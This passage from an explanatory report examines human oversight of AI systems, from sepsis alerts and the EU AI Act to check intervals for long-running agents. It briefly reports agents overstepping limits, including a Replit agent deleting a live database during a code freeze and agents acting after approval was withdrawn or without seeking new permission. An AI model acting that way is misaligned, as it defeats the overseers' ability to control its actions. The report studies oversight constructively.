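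Sometimes no single person has enough information to notice the change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, people in the systemic layer look for patterns across many cases, and people in the compliance layer enforce rules and contracts. Gaube and colleagues also say that overseers should be able to see signs of a mismatch between the training and deployment contexts.

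The earlier example of a new virus shows why the layers need to communicate. The virus doubled the number of alerts from 100 to 200 a week and cut the share that were correct from 20% to 12.5%. Suppose a nurse responds to ten alerts a week. The chance that at most one is correct is 38% in a normal week and 64% after the virus arrives, so the nurse can learn little from one bad week. An analyst who looks at all 200 alerts would expect 40 to be correct at the old rate, and finding only 25 would be very unlikely by chance. But the analyst has to wait for the outcomes and can't identify the cause from the total, while the nurse may already know that a virus is going round.

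People affected by a decision may know relevant facts too. The EDPS recommends giving them ways to appeal and report errors, and passing what they report to the overseers. For instance, a loan applicant may know that their income dropped because of parental leave, which the lender's records might not show.

### Self-control, automation bias and loss of skill

Sterz and colleagues count the ability to stay attentive as part of self-control. If overseeing a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight will fail even if that person has all the information and controls they need.

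Sterz and colleagues also discuss automation bias, in which an overseer relies on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. Such an overseer can miss a wrong answer and is unlikely to find the outside facts that would show the question is wrong.

The bias is most likely with systems that usually work well, because people then have good reason to focus on other things. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

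However, frequent agreement does not prove automation bias. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have trusted the system too much, or its recommendations may usually have been right. To find out which, someone would have to examine what the officers did when the system was wrong.

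A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how little time an inattentive overseer may have. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, reconstruct it from the official investigation. An Uber test car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, leaving the safety driver nothing to do. Its software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but its developers had not programmed it to recognise someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk. For about four seconds it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver, who was allegedly watching a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without a warning, but the warning came too late for any driver to rely on it alone.

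*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this kind of difficulty. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people with the rest, which are often the hardest. People also get less practice, because the machine does the routine work. In a passage the EDPS quotes, Bainbridge adds that an organisation installs a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because the operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

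This objection is strongest when the overseer has to check the calculation. A nurse cannot recompute a risk score from hundreds of records, but can still notice that half the staff are ill. Recognising that the problem has changed can therefore be easier than checking the answer. But people learn which changes matter by doing the work, so someone who has only ever approved a machine's decisions may not have learned this.

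The EDPS gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disengaged, so the pilots had to fly manually. They did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. Investigators found that the pilots had too little training in flying manually in such situations. The accident does not show how much skill pilots lose by relying on an autopilot, because these pilots may never have learned the necessary skill.

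Practice can help. The EDPS cites research in which exposing operators to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. It also describes airport scanners that occasionally insert an image of a fictional weapon into a scan and then show the operator whether they spotted it. This keeps operators alert to threats that somebody has already thought of. A hospital would need different exercises to train staff to notice a changed problem. For example, it could simulate a staff shortage in which the alert's scores are correct but its threshold is wrong.

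### Intentions and the employer's goals

Overseers also have to want to reduce risk. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the program whenever it ranks people of colour highly. In a more ordinary case, an overseer's duties conflict. A recruitment manager may be responsible both for choosing the best candidates and for correcting unfairness in the program that ranks them, and correcting it may mean interviewing people who look weaker on the program's measure.

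An overseer who thinks the objective is wrong may have to disagree with the employer who chose it. A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, summarised by the EDPS, suggests that many people will not. In experiments on hiring and lending decisions, 1,400 professionals received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, recommendations from a system without that design, or no recommendations. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests before fairness. The study measured responses to discrimination, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would respond to an outdated objective.

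An employer's targets can have the same effect. Robodebt, an Australian system that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records and issued demands for repayment. Staff were supposed to review the demands, but managers set targets for how many staff issued, and many staff approved them without checking them properly.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that making overseers justify their decisions may make them more attentive, but that someone who has to write a report after every override may avoid overriding at all. So that the extra work doesn't fall only on overrides, an employer could also ask overseers to justify a sample of the recommendations they accept.

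### Three kinds of human involvement

Chiodo and colleagues classify human involvement by how a person's contributions can affect a computation. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can pause to ask an outside source for an answer, and treat the person as that source. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and merely being able to stop the machine does not count.

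In the table, *m*(*x*) is what the machine computes from its inputs, and *h* is the person's response to what the machine presents. The examples use a route planner.

| Kind | Final output | Example | Can the person change the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | *m*(*x*), or nothing if the person stops the machine | The driver accepts or ignores a single route | No, only refuse the answer |
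| Endpoint action | *h*(*m*(*x*)) | The driver chooses between the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient one and others | Only by choosing among the options offered |
| Involved interaction | depends on a series of answers, each of which can affect what the machine does next | The driver wants to visit a sibling, and the planner asks about the trip before suggesting a train or another day | Yes, if the exchange allows it |

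The planner in the last row leaves open whether the problem is to find a route by car. Similarly, Chiodo and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring system that prompts a person to consider whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, or what could replace a missing credit history. The person can then change the inputs before the system produces a score.

The number of questions a person is asked is a poor guide to how much influence they have. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions in a fixed order is nearly equivalent, as a computation, to choosing once at the end from a list of every possible combination of answers. Even an unlimited number of questions may cover only things the machine's designers thought of. To report a new virus or a different goal, a person needs a way to raise something the questions don't cover, and the machine or its operators need a way to act on it.

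Oversight also depends on what people do in practice. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that when lenders rely heavily on an agency's score, this amounts to a "solely automated" decision under data-protection law, even if a person at the lender formally makes the decision. Chiodo and colleagues see this as an apparent endpoint action that had become trivial monitoring, because the person considered only the score.

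More involvement also tires people, can let errors build up over many exchanges, and makes it harder to tell whether the person or the machine caused a failure. Chiodo and colleagues still recommend involved interaction where possible, with endpoint action as the minimum when the stakes are high.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

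- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Two of these abilities go beyond checking outputs. Understanding a system's limitations could include knowing the assumptions behind its formulation of the problem, and an overseer who decides not to use the system can reject that formulation as well as the output. But the list does not mention the target or the objective. Sterz and colleagues, who analysed the text shortly before its final adoption, point out that it does not mention the system's inputs either.

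*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a broader aim from the Act's preamble, that people should ensure that systems "are used as intended". The preamble helps to interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. This aim would cover a hospital that used a sepsis alert for a purpose its developers never planned, but not obviously one that used the alert exactly as intended after the problem it was designed for had changed.

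*Article 14* is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. These people check whether the identification is correct, which they can do without asking whether the police still have a reason to look for the person.

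These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The human-oversight obligations for Annex III systems are otherwise unchanged, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

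The delay happened partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly provided more time, though she thinks the Act demands too much. Chiodo and colleagues criticise the Act for the opposite reason. The word "effective" implies that trivial monitoring is not enough, but the Act does not specify what kind of involvement would be enough.

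### Institutional criticism and the case for keeping oversight

The EDPS concludes that human oversight is often symbolic and can make a defective system look safe. It says that people cannot make up for a system that is scientifically unreliable or violates fundamental rights, and that authorities should prohibit unlawful systems instead of relying on someone to catch their errors. It also calls for standard ways to measure whether overseers actually prevent harm.

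Writing for Data & Society, Passi and Singh similarly argue that developers of AI agents tend to give users pause buttons and approval prompts, but less help understanding what an agent has done. The user may then become a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the researcher Madeleine Elish for a person who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. After the Arizona crash, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

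Passi and Singh want developers and the organisations that use agents to share the responsibility. Developers should make it possible to trace each part of an output to the steps that produced it. Organisations should decide in advance who can stop an agent, inspect its records or contest its results, and give those people the time and expertise to do it.

Neither institution recommends removing people. Passi and Singh argue that oversight will always be necessary because an agent can go wrong both when it turns a goal into a plan and when it turns the plan into actions. Better agents will fail less often, but their failures will be harder to notice because users will expect them less. The EDPS sees a role for human judgement when a system meets conditions its designers did not expect, if people have enough time and a suitable interface. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which people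 caught a system's errors, and warn against dismissing oversight before establishing what makes it effective.

Most of the evidence against oversight comes from people who had to approve or reject outputs, often with little time, authority or outside information. That evidence is a good reason to stop relying on such arrangements, but a weaker reason not to ask people who know the situation whether the problem has changed. Adding an input such as the staff rota may still work better than an overseer for changes that people can foresee, but somebody must first realise that staffing matters.

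## When to check the problem, and who may revise it

In March 2020, hospital staff knew that a new virus was spreading and that colleagues were falling ill. To decide whether either fact should change how they used the sepsis alert, they needed to know the assumptions behind it. A hospital could have written these down when it first turned the alert on, but one that never did had to work them out during the emergency.

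### A procedure for checking premises

The procedure has four steps. Staff write down the premises that the problem formulation relies on and, for each one, an observable sign that it has failed. They then arrange to get evidence of that sign from outside the system's record. Finally, they name who may pause the system and who may change its objective. Li and colleagues recommend designing oversight in a similar order. Designers first ask what information a judgment needs and whether the system's record can supply it, then decide who checks and how often, and then specify who may revise the goal.

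One way to find the premises is to go through the parts of the formulation and ask what each takes for granted. For the sepsis alert, the list might begin like this:

| Part | Premise | Sign that it has failed | Evidence from outside the alert's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An antibiotic order means that a doctor suspects a bacterial infection | doctors prescribe antibiotics to most of a ward | laboratory cultures, doctors' reasons for prescribing |
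| Inputs and target | The mix of infections behind a fever stays about the same | a new infection reaches the area, or fewer alerts prove right | virus tests, public health notices, a doctor's review of past alerts |
| Target | Every case of sepsis calls for the same response | doctors begin to treat some causes differently | new treatment guidelines |
| Actions | Somebody is free to respond to an alert | alerts go unanswered for longer than an agreed time | reports from nurses |
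| Objective | A missed case costs nine times as much as a needless alert | patients per nurse exceed an agreed number | the staff rota |

A sign that depends on counting needs a threshold, and setting it involves the same trade-off as setting the alert's. Suppose doctors review 100 alerts a week, of which 20 are right on average, and the hospital investigates whenever 12 or fewer are right. If nothing has changed, chance alone would trigger an investigation about one week in 40. The virus in the earlier example cuts the share of correct alerts to 12.5%, which would trigger an investigation in about half the weeks. The hospital would typically notice within about two weeks, plus the time needed to confirm the diagnoses. A rule that reacts to the first local case of the virus would be faster, but only if someone had listed the mix of infections as a premise.

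Outside evidence also has to reach the people who decide. Dietterich's *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* describes a Patriot missile crew that was new to its equipment and had lost radio contact with other teams. The system misidentified a returning British fighter jet as a ballistic missile. The crew trusted the system and launched a missile that killed two people.

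Several people may share the power to act. A nurse can ignore one alert, and a hospital can pause all of them. At Michigan, an operations committee had set the threshold, while Epic had chosen the labels behind the first version. Pausing can also do harm. With normal staffing, the 200 weekly alerts in the earlier virus example still add a net 50 points, so a hospital that cannot tell the two groups of patients apart loses by pausing. When there are too few nurses and each needless alert subtracts 3 points, the same 200 alerts lose 300 points a week, and pausing is right. Anyone who may pause the alerts therefore needs to know about the staffing as well as the virus.

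### How far apart regular checks can be

Nobody can list every premise, so a system also needs regular checks for changes that nobody expected. Li and colleagues prove that no general test carried out beforehand could replace these checks. A system could, for example, run another program in the background and switch to a different goal if that program ever finishes. Predicting whether the system will always keep its goal would then require predicting whether the program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. Developers can still check a particular system over a fixed period.

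For long tasks, Li and colleagues derive a rule for how far apart the checks can be. They divide the task into steps. One step might be a cycle in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. Let *p* be the lowest probability that a step is right, given that all the steps before it were right. The probability that *L* steps in a row are all right is then at least *p*^*L*. If an organisation wants this to be at least τ before anybody checks, it needs:

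*p*^*L* ≥ τ, so *L* ≤ ln τ / ln *p*, and the longest segment is *L*\* = ⌊ln τ / ln *p*⌋

The inequality reverses because ln *p* is negative, and the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.95, the chance that every step is right is 51% after 13 steps and 49% after 14, so *L*\* is 13 for τ = 0.5.

| Probability that a step is right | Longest segment for τ = 0.5 | Longest segment for τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
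| 0.95 | 13 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.999 | 692 steps | 105 steps |

The rule doesn't require the steps to be independent, because *p* is already conditional on the earlier steps. The rule is also conservative, since an agent may repair an early mistake later in the segment. But someone has to measure *p* for each use of a system.

A check can miss errors too. Li and colleagues consider a task of 100 steps with *p* = 0.95, a check at least every 13 steps, and a 99% chance that a check repairs any error present. The probability that at least one of the eight checks lets an error through is at most 3.8%. For a single check at the end, the limit is 1%, because there is only one opportunity to miss something. Li and colleagues warn that the two limits cover different events and cannot rank the schedules. If *p* is exactly 0.95, the agent has a 99.4% chance of making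 at least one mistake before the single check, and the 1% limit assumes that mistakes are still repairable by then and that 100 steps are as easy to check as 13.

### What time horizons imply for the spacing

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent should complete with a given reliability. A 50% horizon resembles a segment with τ = 0.5, but is measured in hours of human work instead of steps. Li and colleagues suggest that horizons can help estimate *p* and *L*\* if they are adjusted to the task.

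The comparison works fairly well for one older model. Li and colleagues report METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% reliability and 20 minutes at 80%. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be 55 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 18 minutes.

Agents can now work for much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, puts the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Again assuming constant risk, a 27-hour horizon allows about 4 hours of work between checks for 90% reliability, and about 23 minutes for 99%. An organisation that needs very reliable work would still have to check often, and perhaps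 more often than every 23 minutes, because an agent may do 23 minutes of human work much faster than a person.

These lengths are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, the 27-hour figure could be as low as about 12 hours or as high as about 62.

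### Checks at events and before irreversible actions

The spacing rule works for mistakes that occur one step at a time. A changed premise makes every later step wrong at once, however well the agent carries it out. To include this in the rule, let *h* be the probability at each step that a premise fails. The probability that a step is right falls to *p*(1 − *h*), and the longest segment becomes:

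⌊ln τ / ln( *p*(1 − *h*) )⌋

Suppose τ is 0.5 and a premise fails at one step in 100. An agent with *p* = 0.999 should work for only 62 steps between checks, and even an agent that never made a mistake of its own should work for only 68. But testers who measured *p* only on tasks with stable premises would allow the first agent 692 steps, and it could spend hundreds of them on the wrong problem. This risk grows as agents improve, because the original rule lets better agents work longer without a check. The correction is hard to apply because premises fail rarely and for different reasons, which makes *h* hard to estimate.

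Checks are therefore also necessary after events such as an unexpected error or a sign from the list of premises, and before any irreversible action. Li and colleagues recommend checks before serious irreversible actions, with automatic safeguards where harm would occur too quickly for a person to respond. They cite a Replit agent that deleted a live database without authorisation during a freeze on code changes, which a scheduled check a few steps later could not have prevented.

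*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested what agents do when, after their first preparation or write, the owner withdraws approval or changes something the task relies on. In 14 cases, the agent could have discovered the change with its tools. GPT completed the task without valid authority in 8 of these cases, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13, while Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered. In another 66 cases, the tools could not have revealed the withdrawal. The paper also describes a protected path on which the system checks the agent's authority again at the moment of writing and locks the relevant records so that nothing can change between the check and the write.

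### Fresh permission when one task becomes another

An agent can also move away from its original problem in small steps. In an example from *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026), a user asks an office assistant to find free meeting slots in a calendar. The assistant also has access to email and messaging, so the software would let it read related emails and contact people, though the user approved neither. The paper calls this authorization drift. Neither checking permission once at the start nor checking each action separately will catch it, because the assistant has permission to use every tool involved.

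In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (2026) proposes that an agent get new permission whenever its task changes materially. The surrounding system should decide whether the new action is allowed, because an agent trying to finish a legitimate task may find workarounds that exceed its authority. In Anthropic's security exercises, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 did not ask for new permission when its target changed. Soto also distinguishes failing to trace how a new task grew out of the approved one from failing to identify what is in scope, and argues that the two need different controls.

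The surrounding system needs some way to recognise a new task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of drift: the agent uses data the task does not need, uses a tool outside the approved set, affects people or systems outside the scope, or leaves effects that outlast the task. Each could serve as a trigger for asking, but all four depend on the agent doing something different. They would not help with the sepsis alert, which kept doing exactly what the hospital had approved while the patients changed.

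### An oversight game with private information on both sides

Asking for permission helps only if the person learns something from the question. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies this with a game in which a human and an AI share a payoff. Only the human knows how much she values each possible outcome, and only the AI knows whether the action it proposes is safe. The AI can act or ask, and if it asks, she can trust it or step in. She cannot stop an action that the AI takes without asking.

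In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator cannot see from the floor. The retrieval is worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so on average she expects:

0.70 × 430 + 0.30 × (−840) = +49

She would therefore let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a 100-point penalty and the robot predicts that she would approve, so it does not ask, and the load is likely to fall.

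The outcome changes if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question then tells the operator that the shelf is unsafe, and she stops the retrieval. The robot is unsure whether she is the kind of operator who would want to stop a hazardous retrieval. Let *b* be the probability that she is. If stepping in costs nothing, asking is worthwhile for the team when:

*b* > 100 / 840 ≈ 0.12

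Tong proves that this threshold does not depend on how likely the operator initially thought a hazard was. But an operator who draws no conclusion from the question steps in only if she already put the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34%. When her estimate is no higher than that and *b* is above 0.12, the robot takes a harmful action that better communication would have prevented.

Repeated play can solve the problem in two ways. First, the operator may learn from the outcomes she sees. Tong proves that this takes a finite number of rounds on average if outcomes are informative enough, but in the warehouse she would have to see loads fall in order to learn. Second, the robot can ask every time the hazard is present, even though the operator ignores the first question. If she takes that question into account from the next round on, asking every time is better than never asking,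 provided that *b* exceeds the earlier threshold divided by γ, the weight of the next round relative to the current one.

The game keeps the operator's goal and the robot's knowledge fixed throughout, so it does not cover a problem that changes between rounds. Tong names extending it to changing physical conditions as the main open problem. The game also assumes that the AI recognises the hazard and shares the human's goal, but some of Anthropic's models had discounted evidence that their targets were real. The game's practical lesson is that questions should be rare enough to be informative. Ward staff who get hundreds of alerts, most of them wrong, have little reason to treat another as evidence of an emergency.

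### Practices from high-reliability organisations

Some organisations have long experience of looking for failures that nobody predicted. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied air traffic control, nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, where accidents are rare although the work is dangerous. Dietterich draws on their studies and lists five properties of these "high-reliability organisations", which a hospital could apply to its alert.

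| Property | What it involves | Possible use with the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | assuming that the system has unseen ways of failing, and treating near misses as symptoms | investigate a false alarm that nearly kept a nurse from another emergency |
| Reluctance to simplify | trying to understand the whole situation | look for other causes before blaming a surge in alerts on sicker patients |
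| Sensitivity to operations | keeping track of current conditions | discuss staffing and local infections at each change of shift |
| Commitment to resilience | practising how to contain errors and improvise | rehearse a day without the alert |
| Deference to expertise | letting whoever can solve the problem decide in a crisis, whatever their rank | let an infection specialist decide whether to pause the alert |

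Dietterich also mentions surgical teams in which any member who notices a problem may halt the operation. Similarly, a junior nurse could have the right to demand a review of the alert. Many more people could then raise a concern than could change the objective.

His list of what a robust system must survive starts with errors in the problem formulation. He suggests that people can enlarge the problem when the existing one has no solution, while the AI checks whether their plan breaks any limit it knows about. In a talk that predates today's language models, he gave autonomous AI an A for keeping track of a situation, a B for detecting anomalies, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising solutions. Those grades are out of date, but the tasks are still useful ones to test.

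Good organisation may not be enough to prevent accidents. Dietterich cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that accidents are inevitable in extremely complex systems. Dietterich himself says that nobody should deploy AI without making sure that the human organisation around it is highly reliable.

### Whether people must decide

Dietterich expects that even very powerful AI systems will have a human team around them that decides their goals and how much autonomy they get. Li and colleagues argue that any system that serves human purposes requires this. An authorised person or institution sets the goal such a system pursues. Checking whether the system still serves that goal requires only the right evidence, so a machine that has the evidence can do it. Changing the goal takes authority, which people get from rules, however skilled they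 are. AI may analyse the options and advise.

Li and colleagues illustrate the point with Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the standard its chatbot had stated.

One objection is that AI may become better than people at noticing that a problem has changed. A capable system could read every laboratory result, staff rota and public health notice as it appeared, without getting tired. People miss such changes, and they see exceptions that do not exist, as most of the bail judges did. Li and colleagues themselves cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.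 If the AI were clearly better, waiting for a person's approval could make decisions slower and worse. The AI might even be better than a hospital committee at predicting which objective the committee would choose after careful thought.

Much of this argument is empirical. Researchers could hide changes in a simulated hospital, give people and AI systems the same information, and compare how many changes each caught, how quickly, and with how many false alarms. Existing evidence is less direct. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR gave models tasks that require judgement. Its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task tests whether a model notices a changed premise, and the gap between models and people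 may close. Li and colleagues' claim that machines can do the checking is also empirical, and they say that each use needs its own validation.

Who may change the objective is a normative question. Suppose an AI correctly detects a shortage of nurses and calculates that raising the alert's threshold from 0.10 to 0.25 would free them for other patients. The change would delay treatment for some people with sepsis so that others could get care sooner. Predicting more accurately how many people would gain or lose would not establish who has the right to make that choice for them.

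People can avoid much of the practical conflict by deciding in advance. A hospital committee could approve both thresholds and let the staff rota determine which one applies, so the program would still be applying the committee's objective. Li and colleagues accept such delegation, provided that the authority traces back to people or institutions. A hospital could go further and let an AI choose any threshold within a range, as long as the committee could reverse the choice.

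The disagreement is sharpest over a power that people could not take back. Someone who cares only about results might grant it to an AI that reliably chose better objectives than people do, but someone who thinks people have a right to govern the systems that affect them would refuse, even if that meant somewhat worse results. No benchmark can settle this, and neither does the argument by Li and colleagues, which starts from systems that serve human purposes under human authority. They also leave open which people should have that authority. A hospital committee, the patients and a regulator might all claim it, and Li and colleagues say that society has to judge whether the chosen standard is legitimate.

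The empirical question still affects how much control people's authority gives them in practice. A committee can formally approve a new objective without understanding why the AI recommended it. Li and colleagues therefore require that whoever signs off has the evidence, time and powers to refuse. This requirement overlaps with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. If AI systems come to notice changes that people cannot follow, meeting the requirement will depend on whether the systems can explain those changes well enough for people to judge them.
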